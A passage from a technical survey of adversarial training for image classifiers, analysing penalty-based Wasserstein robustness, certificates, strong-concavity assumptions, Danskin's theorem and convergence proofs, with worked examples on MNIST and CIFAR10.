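The second inequality holds because, when the penalty γ is fixed, the images no longer share a budget. The adversary can therefore treat each image separately, and F_γ already includes its best choice for each one.

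Equality is harder to prove. The adversary chooses a transport plan, which may split an image's weight between several perturbations. The average loss and average cost are both linear in the plan, however irregular the loss is in δ, and leaving every image unchanged has zero cost. Convex duality then gives a γ at which the two sides are equal.

Sinha and colleagues do not search for that γ. They fix the price in advance and accept whatever amount of perturbation results.

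### How large the penalty has to be

The smoothness constant ℓ bounds all changes in the gradient at once, but separate constants are more useful here. Let ℓ_δδ bound how fast the δ-gradient of the loss changes with δ, ℓ_θθ how fast the θ-gradient changes with θ, and ℓ_θδ how fast either gradient changes with the other variable.

In any direction, the loss curves upward in δ by at most ℓ_δδ. If the cost is 1-strongly convex, the term −γc(δ) curves downward by at least γ. The penalized loss is therefore strongly concave in δ with

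    μ = γ − ℓ_δδ    whenever γ > ℓ_δδ

The cost ‖δ‖² has curvature 2, so for this cost μ = 2γ − ℓ_δδ, and γ only has to exceed ℓ_δδ/2.

By the argument of the second section, applied with the separate constants, F_γ is smooth with constant

    ℓ_F = ℓ_θθ + ℓ_θδ² / (γ − ℓ_δδ)

As γ grows, the second term goes to zero, leaving ℓ_θθ, the smoothness constant of ordinary training. A large γ makes robust training about as easy as ordinary training, but only because the adversary barely changes the inputs.

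### A linear classifier

The logistic loss of a linear classifier shows both the effect of the penalty and its cost. With labels y = ±1, the loss is

    L = log(1 + exp(−y θ·(x + δ)))

Suppose a linear classifier with logistic loss has a weight vector θ of norm 4, and the adversary adds a perturbation δ to the image x. The loss, as a function of δ, has curvature 16s(1 − s) in the direction of θ, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−yθ·(x + δ))), and zero curvature at right angles to θ. The curvature is never negative, so the loss is convex in δ, whereas the theorems assume strong concavity. Subtracting γ‖δ‖² lowers the curvature by 2γ in every direction. Since the curvature of the loss is at most 4, the adversary's problem becomes strongly concave when γ exceeds 2.

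The worst perturbation points along −yθ, the direction that lowers the margin fastest. Setting the derivative to zero gives its length t:

    t = (2/γ) s(4t − m)

Since s is always below 1, the perturbation's length is always below 2/γ. For γ = 4 this limit is 0.5, and only badly misclassified images come close to it.

| γ | μ | Upper limit on length | Length at m = 0 | Length at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
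| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.422 | 0.078 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.034 |
| 16 | 28 | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.016 |

An image with a large margin hardly moves. The formula also shows that the adversary reverses a correct classification only if the image is less than 1/γ from the boundary, which is 0.25 for γ = 4. Since strong concavity requires γ > 2, an adversary covered by the theory cannot reverse this classifier's decision on an image more than 0.5 from the boundary, whereas a hard limit of r = 1 would allow it.

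With a smaller penalty, the adversary's problem can have several solutions. For a single pixel with θ = 4, x = 1, y = 1 and γ = 1, the perturbations −0.04 and −1.96 are both optimal. The θ-gradient is about −0.02 at the first and 0.94 at the second, so φ_γ has a kink at this θ.

The threshold for γ also depends on θ. The curvature of the logistic loss is at most ‖θ‖²/4, so γ = 4 is large enough only if ‖θ‖ stays below about 5.7. No fixed γ works for every θ, even for this simple classifier. Any theorem that assumes one set of smoothness constants for all θ therefore applies only if the parameters stay bounded.

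Strong concavity is sufficient for a well-behaved worst-case loss, but it isn't necessary. Drop the penalty and impose a hard Euclidean limit r instead. The loss is convex in δ again, yet for every nonzero θ the maximizer is unique: δ = −y r θ/‖θ‖. The worst-case loss is

    Φ(θ) = log(1 + exp(−y θ·x + r‖θ‖))

which is differentiable everywhere except at θ = 0. Here the round shape of the allowed set provides the uniqueness that strong concavity would otherwise provide. What is missing is a uniform bound on how fast the maximizer moves, because near θ = 0 a tiny change in θ can reverse its direction. The shape of the set matters too. If r limits each pixel separately, the term r‖θ‖ becomes r Σ|θ_j|, and Φ has a kink wherever any single coordinate of θ is zero.

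### Convergence with an approximate attack

In each round, the training algorithm of Sinha and colleagues picks one random training image and attacks it with multi-step ascent on the penalized loss. Each attack starts from δ = 0 and stops when the penalized loss is within ω of its maximum.

Let Δ be the initial excess of F_γ over its minimum, and let σ² bound the variance of the gradient from a single image. For a suitable constant step size, Theorem 2 of Sinha and colleagues states that after T steps

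    average of E‖∇F_γ(θ_t)‖²  ≤  σ √(8 ℓ_F Δ / T)  +  2 ℓ_θδ² ω / (γ − ℓ_δδ)

(The proof as printed gives 18 instead of 8, which doesn't change the rate.) The first term shrinks like 1/√T, as it does for ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a smooth nonconvex function, so getting it below ε² takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps.

The second term is an error floor caused by the inexact attack, and longer training does not lower it. If δ brings a μ-strongly concave function within ω of its maximum value, then δ lies within √(2ω/μ) of the maximizer. The θ-gradient is then wrong by at most ℓ_θδ times that distance, and squaring this bound gives the floor. With ℓ_θδ = 1, μ = 4 and ω = 0.01, the floor is 0.005, so the theorem cannot guarantee a typical gradient norm below about 0.07 for any T. More ascent steps lower the floor, and under strong concavity each tenfold reduction in ω takes about the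 same number of extra steps.

Because every attack starts afresh from the clean image, the algorithm has no perturbations to store between rounds, and σ² doesn't grow with the size of the training set, as it does when GDA tracks all n perturbations on random batches. (Later experiments run GDA itself on the penalized objective.)

The theorem requires a loss that is smooth in the pixels, which excludes ReLU networks. Sinha and colleagues replace ReLU with the exponential linear unit (ELU), which outputs z for positive inputs and e^z − 1 for negative ones, so its slope has no jump. They also avoid ReLU because, as they show, finding the worst perturbation within per-pixel limits is NP-hard for some ReLU networks.

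### The robustness certificate

The duality inequality holds for every budget, so a trained network comes with an upper bound on its worst-case loss. If every perturbation has length at most r, the average cost is at most r². Hence, for every r,

    average worst-case loss within r  ≤  γr² + F_γ(θ)

For the earlier linear classifier, with γ = 4 and a single image of margin 2, F_γ = 0.145. The bound compares with the true worst case as follows.

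| r | Worst-case loss within r | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.145 |
| 0.078 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 0.2 | 0.263 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.145 |

The certificate is exact at r = 0.078, the length that the penalized adversary chose for this image, and becomes loose at larger radii.

Computing F_γ requires the true inner maximum. If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, the computed F_γ is too small and the certificate may be false. Strong concavity rules out lower peaks and also bounds the error from stopping early. If the gradient in δ has norm g when ascent stops, the value reached is at most g²/(2μ) below the maximum, and one can add this amount to the bound.

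For new images from the same source, Sinha and colleagues add a statistical error term. It scales as √(d/n) for d parameters and n training images, so it can easily exceed the loss itself when a network has more parameters than training images. They concede that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use. Computing the certificate on a particular set of test images instead avoids the statistical term, but the certificate then covers only those images.

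Their main experiment trained a small convolutional ELU network on the MNIST handwritten digits. They set γ ≈ 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image (9.21). Test accuracy without an attack was at least 99% for this method and all the alternatives. The certificate is shown only as a curve, which omits the statistical term and stays above the measured worst-case loss on test images.

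With this γ, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ to about 0.18, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of them. The theorem requires strong concavity for every image and every θ, so even the first run does not strictly meet its conditions. Sinha and colleagues call the method a heuristic for larger perturbations.

The comparison with PGD training followed the same pattern. The penalized method matched or beat the alternatives against small perturbations but did worse against large ones, especially when the limit on the attack applied to each pixel separately.

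That last weakness matters because most work on adversarial training uses a per-pixel limit. Penalizing the square of the largest pixel change would match such a limit, but this penalty lacks the necessary curvature. At δ = (1, 0), for instance, a small change in the second pixel leaves the largest change at 1, so the penalty is flat in that direction. Sinha and colleagues state that their convergence theorem fails for this penalty.

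At γ = 0.37, the Euclidean certificate is too loose to be useful against an attack that changes each pixel of an MNIST image by up to 0.3. The image has 784 pixels, so changing each by 0.3 gives a perturbation of length 28 × 0.3 = 8.4, nearly the length of an average image. The penalty term γr² alone is then about 26, while a classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of only 2.3. A smaller γ would reduce the penalty term, but the strong concavity that makes F_γ computable is already failing at γ = 0.18.

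### Certificates that do not need concavity

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) shows that a certificate is possible without a concave inner problem. It bounds the worst-case loss under a Wasserstein adversary, and the loss need not be smooth, differentiable or even Lipschitz. Let G(u) be the largest rise in loss that a perturbation of cost at most u can cause on any training image. Chu proves that a Wasserstein adversary with budget τ can raise the average loss by at most the value at τ of the smallest concave function that lies above G.

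This bound is closely related to the dual formula. The smallest concave function above G is the lower envelope of all straight lines above G. The lowest such line with slope γ has, at τ, the height

    γτ + max over training images of [ φ_γ(θ; x, y) − L(θ, x, y) ]

The dual formula takes the average over images, while this expression takes the maximum. The two bounds agree for a single image, but Chu's bound can be looser for several. The advantage of Chu's bound is that it depends on a single function of one variable, which can be replaced with a simpler upper bound.

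That replacement is essential for neural networks because computing G exactly is usually intractable. Chu therefore bounds the growth of each layer and combines the bounds. For a single sigmoid unit s(z), an input change of size t can change the output by at most s(t/2) − s(−t/2). At t = 4 this is 0.76, while the usual Lipschitz bound t/4 gives 1. At t = 8 the two values are 0.96 and 2. The first bound is tighter because it accounts for the sigmoid flattening out, which a Lipschitz constant does not capture.

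Strong concavity is therefore no longer the only way to certify a trained network, but Chu's bounds do not show that gradient descent will find a robust one. The convergence theorem still requires the penalty to dominate the curvature of the loss.

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) addresses robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving against attacks on its training images while getting worse against attacks on new ones. Its method trains the network against adversarial noise and sampling error together. The paper proves a bound on the adversarial loss on test data, and the probability that this bound fails decays exponentially with the sample size. However, the method does not make the inner maximization easier.

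### Weights over a finite set of attacks

Another approach keeps the hard limit r but gives the adversary fewer perturbations to choose from. Nouiehed and colleagues prepare ten attacks on each MNIST image, one for each digit j. Attack j runs projected gradient ascent on the difference between the network's score for digit j and its score for the correct digit. When j is the correct digit, this difference is always zero, so the attack returns the clean image.

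Let L₁, …, L₁₀ be the losses on the ten resulting images. The adversary picks the largest, and this choice has an equivalent form with continuous variables:

    max(L₁, …, L₁₀) = max over w of Σ_j w_j L_j,    with w_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_j = 1

The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, and it equals that entry when all the weight is on it. The right side is linear in w, so the inner problem is concave no matter how irregular the loss is as a function of the pixels. Subtracting (μ/2)Σ_j w_j², the same penalty as in their fairness experiment, makes it μ-strongly concave.

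The regularizer spreads the weight over attacks with similar losses, so the weights shift gradually instead of jumping when a different attack becomes the strongest. For example, if there are only two attacks, with losses 2 and 1.5, the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25 when μ = 1. When μ is 0.5 or less, the stronger attack gets all the weight.

Nouiehed and colleagues trained a small convolutional network this way with r = 0.4. They compared their method with Mądry and colleagues' PGD training and with TRADES, which won a robustness competition at NeurIPS 2018. The table gives test accuracy in percent, without an attack and under a 40-step PGD attack at three radii.

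| Training method | Training radius | No attack | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.35 | 98.58 | 94.64 | 91.41 | 78.67 |
| TRADES | 0.35 | 97.37 | 94.41 | 92.69 | 85.74 |
| TRADES | 0.40 | 97.21 | 95.01 | 94.36 | 94.11 |
| Ten weighted attacks | 0.40 | 98.20 | 96.00 | 95.17 | 94.22 |

The lead of almost 16 points over PGD training at r = 0.4 is misleading, because the PGD network never trained on perturbations that large. In the two TRADES rows, raising the training radius from 0.35 to 0.40 added more than 8 points at r = 0.4. Compared with TRADES at the same training radius, training with the weighted attacks gains 1 point on clean images, about 1 point at r = 0.2, and only 0.1 at r = 0.4. Ten attacks per image are therefore enough to compete with established methods on MNIST.

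The experiment is only a weak test of the convergence theory, however. Nouiehed and colleagues acknowledge that their ReLU network and the projection in the attacks make the objective nonsmooth, contrary to their assumptions. They also left out the regularizer because its best value was almost zero, so the inner problem in this experiment was linear and not strongly concave. Razaviyayn and colleagues, a group that includes Nouiehed, reprint these results in their survey and add that, unlike the two alternatives, the method has theoretical convergence guarantees. Those guarantees apply to the algorithm on smooth problems, so they don't cover the training run that produced these results.

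There is a further difficulty, which a smooth network would not remove. The attacked image x̂_j is the output of ten ascent steps that use the current network, so it changes with θ. The gradient of its loss has two parts:

    d/dθ L(θ, x̂_j(θ), y) = ∇_θ L + (dx̂_j/dθ)ᵀ ∇_x L

By Danskin's theorem, the gradient needs no term for how the best weights w change with θ, but the second term here remains. It would drop out in the same way only if x̂_j maximized the loss, and attack j instead increases a difference of scores and stops after ten steps. A training run that treats the attacked images as fixed, as ordinary adversarial training does, therefore does not follow the gradient of the function that the theorem covers. To follow it, training would have to differentiate through all ten steps.

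The finite set also gives no upper bound on the loss. The maximum over ten attacks cannot exceed the maximum over all perturbations within r, so a low value may just mean that the attacks were poor. The survey calls them "weak attackers". A fixed grid of perturbations would not solve this problem, because even two values for each of 784 pixels would give about 10²³⁶ images. The penalty of Sinha and colleagues does give an upper bound, since γr² + F_γ(θ) is never below the true worst case when the inner problem is solved exactly, but this bound is informative only for small perturbations. The weighted attacks can train a network at r = 0.4, but they don't certify anything about it.

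## Whether network losses are strongly concave in the perturbation

A hard limit r on the change to each pixel adds no curvature to the adversary's problem, so any strong concavity must come from the network's loss. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that this loss is strongly concave in the perturbation. Its theorem is closer to ordinary adversarial training than the penalty methods are, because it keeps both the limit r and the multi-step attack.

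### A theorem for the hard limit

Wang and colleagues first define a measure of how well an attack has solved the inner problem, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). With f as the loss on a single image, it is

    c(δ) = max over allowed δ′ of ∇_δ f(θ, δ)·(δ′ − δ)
         = r ‖∇_δ f(θ, δ)‖₁ − δ·∇_δ f(θ, δ)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the slopes. The closed form holds because the best δ′ moves every pixel to its limit in the direction that raises the loss. For example, take two pixels with r = 0.03, slopes 2 and −0.5, and δ = (0.03, 0). Then c = 0.075 − 0.06 = 0.015. The first pixel is already at the right limit, and all of the remaining 0.015 comes from the second.

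If the loss is concave in δ, it can rise by at most c(δ) above its current value, so a small c(δ) certifies a strong attack. Without concavity, a small c(δ) does not certify a strong attack, because c(δ) is also zero at local maxima below the global maximum and even at minima, such as δ = 0 for the function δ².

The theorem assumes that the gradients of f are Lipschitz and that f is μ-strongly concave on the allowed set, for every image. Let L bound how fast the θ-gradient changes with the input (the constant ℓ_θδ of the previous section), let ℓ_Φ = ℓ_θθ + L²/μ be the resulting smoothness constant of Φ, and let σ² bound the variance of the batch gradient. If every attack ends with c(δ) ≤ τ, then after T descent steps of a suitable size

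    average of E‖∇Φ(θ_t)‖²  ≤  4σ √(ℓ_Φ Δ / T)  +  2L²τ/μ

As in the theorem of Sinha and colleagues, the second term is a floor set by the accuracy of the attack. With FOSC as the measure of accuracy, strong concavity limits the distance from δ to the maximizer δ*:

    μ‖δ* − δ‖² ≤ ∇_δ f(θ, δ)·(δ* − δ) − ∇_δ f(θ, δ*)·(δ* − δ) ≤ τ

The first product is at most c(δ), and the second is never negative because δ* is the maximizer. The attack is therefore within √(τ/μ) of δ*, and the error in the θ-gradient is at most L√(τ/μ). For L = 1 and τ = 0.1, this bound is √(0.1/μ).

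| μ | Floor on the average squared gradient | Corresponding gradient norm | Largest distance from δ to δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 4.47 | 3.16 |

The last row guarantees that δ lies within 3.16 of the maximizer, which barely narrows it down for CIFAR10. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with r = 8/255 any two allowed perturbations are at most 2r√3072 ≈ 3.48 apart.

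The training algorithm does not enforce a small τ either. It stops each attack once c(δ) falls below a threshold that decreases from 0.5 to 0 during training, but it also stops after ten ascent steps regardless of c(δ). Wang and colleagues measured FOSC while training an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR10. Late in ordinary PGD training, fewer than 30% of the perturbations had a value between 0 and 0.1. With their own schedule, just over 40% did. A bound of τ = 0.1 for every image, which is what the theorem uses, was therefore far from true in both runs.

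FOSC was much lower early in training, and Wang and colleagues conclude that good attacks are easy to find at that stage. But FOSC may also have been low because the network's output hardly depended on the pixels yet. Since c(δ) is at most 2r‖∇_δ f‖₁, such a network will have a low FOSC even under a bad attack.

### The justification for the assumption

Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that the inner problem is typically nonconcave. They later assume strong concavity, which they say "can be verified using the relation between robust optimization and distributional robust optimization", citing Sinha and colleagues.

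The cited result doesn't support strong concavity under a hard limit on the perturbation. The strong concavity constant of Sinha and colleagues, γ − ℓ_δδ, is positive only because of the penalty weight γ, and a hard limit has no penalty. Setting γ = 0 leaves −ℓ_δδ, which is negative, so the loss can curve upward. Sinha and colleagues say that the inner problem with a hard limit is generally nonconcave and that it is therefore unclear whether training converges.

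Duality does not close the gap, because the Wasserstein budget limits only the average cost over all images, while r limits every pixel of every image. Even for an adversary with a Wasserstein budget, the matching γ may be too small to outweigh the curvature of the loss. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization* (2025) still relies on a penalty to make the maximizer unique, which is guaranteed when the penalty curves downward more strongly than the loss can curve upward.

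The theorem's smoothness assumption has a similar problem. For ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues cite results showing that the loss of heavily overparameterized networks is "semi-smooth". These results again cover only smoothness in the weights, but the theorem also needs the θ-gradient to change smoothly with the pixels.

### Curvature in the pixels

A ReLU network's output scores are linear functions of the pixels as long as no unit switches on or off. The scores are still piecewise linear if the network uses max-pooling or batch normalization with fixed statistics. The usual cross-entropy loss is convex in the scores, so within each linear region it is convex in δ and therefore not strongly concave.

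The curvature there has a simple formula. Let p be the probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and let J be the matrix of slopes of the scores with respect to the pixels. The matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, is

    ∇²_δδ f = Jᵀ ( diag(p) − p pᵀ ) J

and the curvature in a direction v is the variance, under p, of the rates at which the scores change along v. A variance is never negative. With ten classes the matrix has rank at most nine, so at any such point on a CIFAR10 image the loss is flat in at least 3,063 of 3,072 independent directions. Strong concavity would need a curvature of −μ or less in all of them. Since the regions fill the allowed set apart from their boundaries, no ReLU classifier with this loss satisfies the assumption, at any θ and for any r above zero.

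The loss can still have peaks inside the allowed set, because its slope may drop suddenly where a unit switches. Such peaks are one reason the inner problem can be as hard as Sinha and colleagues' NP-hardness result implies.

Networks with smooth activations, including most transformers, have an extra term in the Hessian that can be negative, so the calculation above doesn't exclude them. But two simple facts limit μ for any architecture. If the weights of the output layer are all zero, the loss does not depend on the image at all, so no single μ > 0 works for every θ. And strong concavity forces the loss to fall steeply away from its maximum, which is impossible when the maximum itself is low. For any maximizer, some corner of the allowed set is at least r√d away, where d is the number of pixel values. The loss at that corner cannot be negative, so

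    0 ≤ (worst-case loss on the image) − (μ/2) r²d

For CIFAR10 with r = 8/255, r²d is about 3.0, so if the worst-case loss on an image is 0.1, μ can be at most 0.066. For MNIST digits with r = 0.3, r²d is about 71, and the limit at the same loss is 0.0028. As training brings the worst-case loss on some image toward zero, the largest possible μ also goes to zero, and the floor in the theorem rises unless the attacks become more accurate at least as fast.

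Measurements also show upward curvature in a smooth network. Sinha and colleagues subtracted a penalty γ‖δ‖² with γ ≈ 0.18, which lowers the curvature by about 0.37 in every direction. The penalized loss of their ELU network was still not strongly concave for more than 10% of the MNIST training images. For those images, the loss itself must curve upward by at least that much in some direction.

Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors reported in 2019 that adversarial training reduces the curvature of image classifiers' loss, making it much closer to linear in the pixels. When attacks on adversarially trained networks can change each pixel only up to a limit, the perturbations they find also tend to have nearly the largest Euclidean length possible, so almost every pixel must be at its limit. A linear function is likewise maximized by moving each pixel to its limit. Such a function is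 easy to maximize, but its strong concavity constant μ is zero.

A nearly linear loss can have a unique and stable maximizer without any concavity. Suppose an attack ends at a corner of the allowed set where each pixel's slope points outward and has size at least g. Moving pixel j inward by |d_j|, which is at most 2r, costs at least g|d_j| to first order, and upward curvature can win back at most (ℓ_δδ/2)d_j² ≤ ℓ_δδ r|d_j|. Adding up the pixels shows that this corner is the only maximizer whenever

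    g > ℓ_δδ r

A small enough change in θ leaves the corner optimal, so near this θ the worst-case loss is as smooth as f. The condition is easier to meet when r is small. Shrinking the allowed set makes the loss closer to linear over that set but doesn't change the curvature at any point in it, contrary to Wang and colleagues' remark that the inner problem becomes "more concave". The condition is also hard to meet exactly, since a single pixel to which the network is insensitive violates it.

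### What random restarts show

A strongly concave loss has one maximizer, so attacks from different starting points should all end at the same point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on several test images from MNIST and CIFAR10, starting from 100,000 random points in the allowed set for each image and continuing until the loss stopped rising. They did this on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The final losses for each image were tightly concentrated, with no outliers.

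The perturbations were about as far apart as random points of the allowed set, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. On the line between two such perturbations, the loss was lowest in the middle and highest at the ends, whereas a concave loss would be at least as high at the midpoint as the average of the two ends. Cevher's slides in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* also show that perturbations from different initializations stay at distances well above zero from each other, while their losses cluster around a value much larger than the loss on the clean image.

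The concentrated losses suggest that PGD estimates the value of Φ fairly well, although any number of random starts could miss a rare higher peak. They are much weaker evidence that it estimates the gradient of Φ well, because two perturbations with the same loss can have very different θ-gradients. Descent on Φ depends on those gradients.

### The dispute over Danskin's theorem

Mądry and colleagues justify their training step with a corollary of Danskin's theorem, which states that if δ is any maximizer and the gradient ∇_θ f(θ, δ) is not zero, then moving θ against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false when there are several maximizers, because the step can then raise the worst-case loss however small the learning rate is.

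Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a lecture by one of the co-authors, illustrates the problem with θδ on [−1, 1], the example whose worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, the maximizer δ = 1 has a θ-gradient of 1, but moving θ down raises |θ|. Since θ = 0 is already the minimum there, no direction would have helped. A second parameter gives a case where a good direction exists and the training step misses it:

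    f(θ, δ) = θ₁ + 2δθ₂,   −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1,   so   Φ(θ) = θ₁ + 2|θ₂|

At θ = (0, 0) every δ is a maximizer. If the attack returns δ = 1, the θ-gradient is (1, 2), and a descent step of size η moves θ to (−η, −2η). The loss at δ = 1 falls by 5η, but the loss at δ = −1 rises by 3η, so Φ rises too.

This follows from Danskin's theorem, by which the rate of change of Φ in a direction v is the largest value of v·∇_θ f(θ, δ) over all maximizers δ. For v = −(1, 2), the maximizer δ = 1 gives −5 and δ = −1 gives 3, so Φ rises at rate 3. The theorem also implies that Φ rises in the opposite direction, (1, 2), which is possible because Φ has a kink at θ.

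Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several perturbations. It finds the weighted average of their θ-gradients with the smallest norm and steps in the opposite direction. In the example, equal weights on (1, 2) and (1, −2) give (1, 0), and a step against this vector lowers Φ by η. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts the idea to natural-language processing, computing the weights over a finite set of adversarial examples.

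On CIFAR10, Latorre and colleagues report that DDi increased robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. But PGD training still performed better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, which are the networks practitioners mostly use. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher concedes in the lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

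One reason may be that a method can make progress without lowering Φ at every step. If gradient descent continues in the example with η = 0.1, and the attack returns δ = 1 whenever there is a tie, the first steps are:

| Step | θ | Φ(θ) | δ returned by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.3 | −1 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | (−0.3, −0.2) | 0.1 | −1 |
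| 4 | (−0.4, 0) | −0.4 | 1 |

The worst-case loss rises on every other step but falls by 0.2 over each pair of steps. Subgradient methods normally behave this way. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) treats adversarial training as such a method, with the gradient at a worst perturbation as a subgradient of the worst-case loss. If f is smooth, Φ is weakly convex, and the standard theory of subgradient methods then guarantees ε-stationarity in the Moreau sense after order ε⁻⁴ steps. A convergence proof therefore doesn't need the false corollary.

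Exact ties are rare, since a weakly convex Φ has a gradient at almost every θ, but near-ties cause the same problem at realistic step sizes. At θ = (0, 0.001), the maximizer is unique and the training step points downhill, yet any step longer than about 0.0013 raises Φ. The restart experiments found many distant perturbations with nearly equal loss, which suggests that near-ties are common in real networks.

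The subgradient argument also requires the perturbation to be an exact global maximizer. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends Danskin's theorem to losses that are not smooth in θ and warns that a suboptimal perturbation can produce a zero direction, which stops training. For example, take a single ReLU unit with f(θ, δ) = max(0, θδ) and δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, where the loss and the θ-gradient are both 1. An attack that starts at any negative δ stays there because the loss is 0 with no slope, and the θ-gradient there is also 0.

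### Convergence proofs without strong concavity

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, state plainly that the loss is not strongly concave in practice, and they work with a weaker property. If the θ-gradient of f is Lipschitz in both θ and δ, then for any two parameter values

    ‖∇Φ(θ₁) − ∇Φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ ℓ_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2Lr

with subgradients in place of gradients at kinks. Here L measures changes in δ in the same norm as the limit r. The bound holds because two maximizers, however far the second has jumped, can never be more than 2r apart. The gradient of Φ may therefore jump, but only by 2Lr.

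This property guarantees that a small enough descent step along an exact gradient lowers Φ whenever the gradient's norm exceeds 2Lr. In the two-parameter example, L = 2 and r = 1, so the threshold is 4. The gradient (1, 2) has a norm of only 2.24, so the guarantee does not apply. For a per-pixel limit of 8/255 on CIFAR10, with L measured in Euclidean distance, the threshold is 3.48L, which is large unless the θ-gradient changes little with the pixels. Xiao and colleagues note that the property does not improve the convergence rate over the rate for general nonsmooth functions.

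They use it instead to study robust overfitting. When the loss is convex in θ, their bound on the gap between training and test loss contains a term proportional to r that does not shrink as the number of training images grows. If the loss is also strongly concave in the perturbation, Φ is smooth and this term disappears. They consider this prediction inconsistent with the large gaps seen in practice.

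Other proofs rely on approximate convexity in θ instead of concavity in δ. Ruiqi Gao and co-authors gave the first such proof in 2019, for very wide networks. When a network has enough units per layer, training can fit the data while moving each weight only slightly from its random starting value. Over such short distances, the network's outputs are almost linear in θ, so a convex loss of the outputs is almost convex in θ.

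The core of the argument comes from online learning, the study of decisions against a sequence of losses that an opponent may choose. Suppose for simplicity that f is exactly convex in θ. Let δ_t be the perturbation that the attack returns in round t, let θ′ be any fixed comparison network, and let G bound the norm of the θ-gradients. Then each descent step satisfies

    ‖θ_{t+1} − θ′‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ′‖² − 2η [ f(θ_t, δ_t) − f(θ′, δ_t) ] + η²G²

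The loss of θ′ under any perturbation is at most Φ(θ′). Let R be the distance from θ₀ to θ′. Adding up T rounds with the step size η = R/(G√T) gives

    average of f(θ_t, δ_t)  ≤  Φ(θ′) + RG/√T

For example, with R = 10 and G = 1, 10,000 steps bring the average loss to within 0.1 of Φ(θ′). The derivation does not depend on the shape of f in δ or on how the attack works. The result is also stronger than stationarity, because it bounds the loss itself. If the attack finds exact maximizers, the left side is the average of Φ(θ_t), so at least one network in the run has a worst-case loss no higher than the right side.

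The bound is useful only if a comparison network θ′ with low worst-case loss exists close to the random starting point. Gao and co-authors proved that one does, but their result requires width and running time exponential in the input dimension, and an activation function that practitioners do not use. In 2020, Yi Zhang and co-authors removed both restrictions for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They showed that such a network can approximate a step function without moving far from its starting weights, so polynomial width and running time are enough. However, they assume that the training inputs are well separated relative to the perturbation radius.

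These proofs apply to networks that stay almost linear in their weights throughout training. In practice, the weights usually change much more and the network learns new features, so the convexity that the proofs use in place of strong concavity is itself an idealization. The bound also covers only the attack used in training. If that attack is weak, f(θ_t, δ_t) can be small on every training image while Φ(θ_t) remains large.

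## Experiments comparing single-step and many-step inner maximization

Unlike the GDA analyzed in the convergence proofs, ordinary adversarial training uses random restarts and sign steps, and it usually updates the network's weights with momentum or Adam. An experiment with one procedure is evidence about the other only where the same theorem covers both.

### Which proofs cover which procedures

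The restart is the easiest difference to reconcile, because the theorems of Sinha and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues require only that each attack end close enough to the inner maximum, wherever it starts. They also allow sign steps, but neither theorem shows that sign steps get that close. On the function −δ², sign steps of size 0.02 that start at δ = 0.01 alternate between −0.01 and 0.01 and never reach the maximum at 0. If the maximizer is a corner of the allowed set, the projection stops the overshoot and the attack can reach it exactly, given enough steps. With r = 8 and steps of size 2, crossing a pixel's whole allowed range takes eight steps. Mądry and colleagues used seven, so after a random start about one pixel in eight would fall short of its limit, even if the slope of the loss in that pixel never changed sign.

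Both theorems also assume plain gradient descent on θ. Wang and colleagues used momentum in their experiments, and Boţ and Böhm used Adam, so neither theorem covers the runs published with it. Huang, Xuan and colleagues prove convergence for a method with momentum, but their method also corrects each gradient using earlier ones, which ordinary training does not do.

Storing a perturbation for every image brings training closer to the setting of the GDA theorems, but random batches create a new mismatch. The exact-gradient proofs assume one ascent step on every perturbation for each descent step. With 50,000 images and batches of 128, the network takes 391 descent steps between two visits to the same image.

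"Free" adversarial training is the common method that most resembles GDA. It repeats each batch m times in a row, and each pass uses a single gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbations, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes. This is simultaneous GDA with sign steps. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that the perturbations carry over to the next batch. Each image therefore starts with a perturbation fitted to a different image, and the tracking argument no longer applies. The effect of this poor starting point may not last long, because free training uses ascent steps of size r, and two such steps can move a pixel's perturbation from one limit to the other.

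| Procedure | Starting perturbation | Closest theorem | What the theorem leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA with stored perturbations | Last value for the same image | Lin and colleagues; Boţ and Böhm | Long gaps between visits to an image |
| PGD training | Random | Wang and colleagues | Whether attacks reach the required accuracy; momentum |
| Free training | Last value from the previous batch | Simultaneous GDA | The change of images; sign steps |
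| Single-step training | Zero or random | Wang and colleagues | Whether one step reaches the required accuracy |

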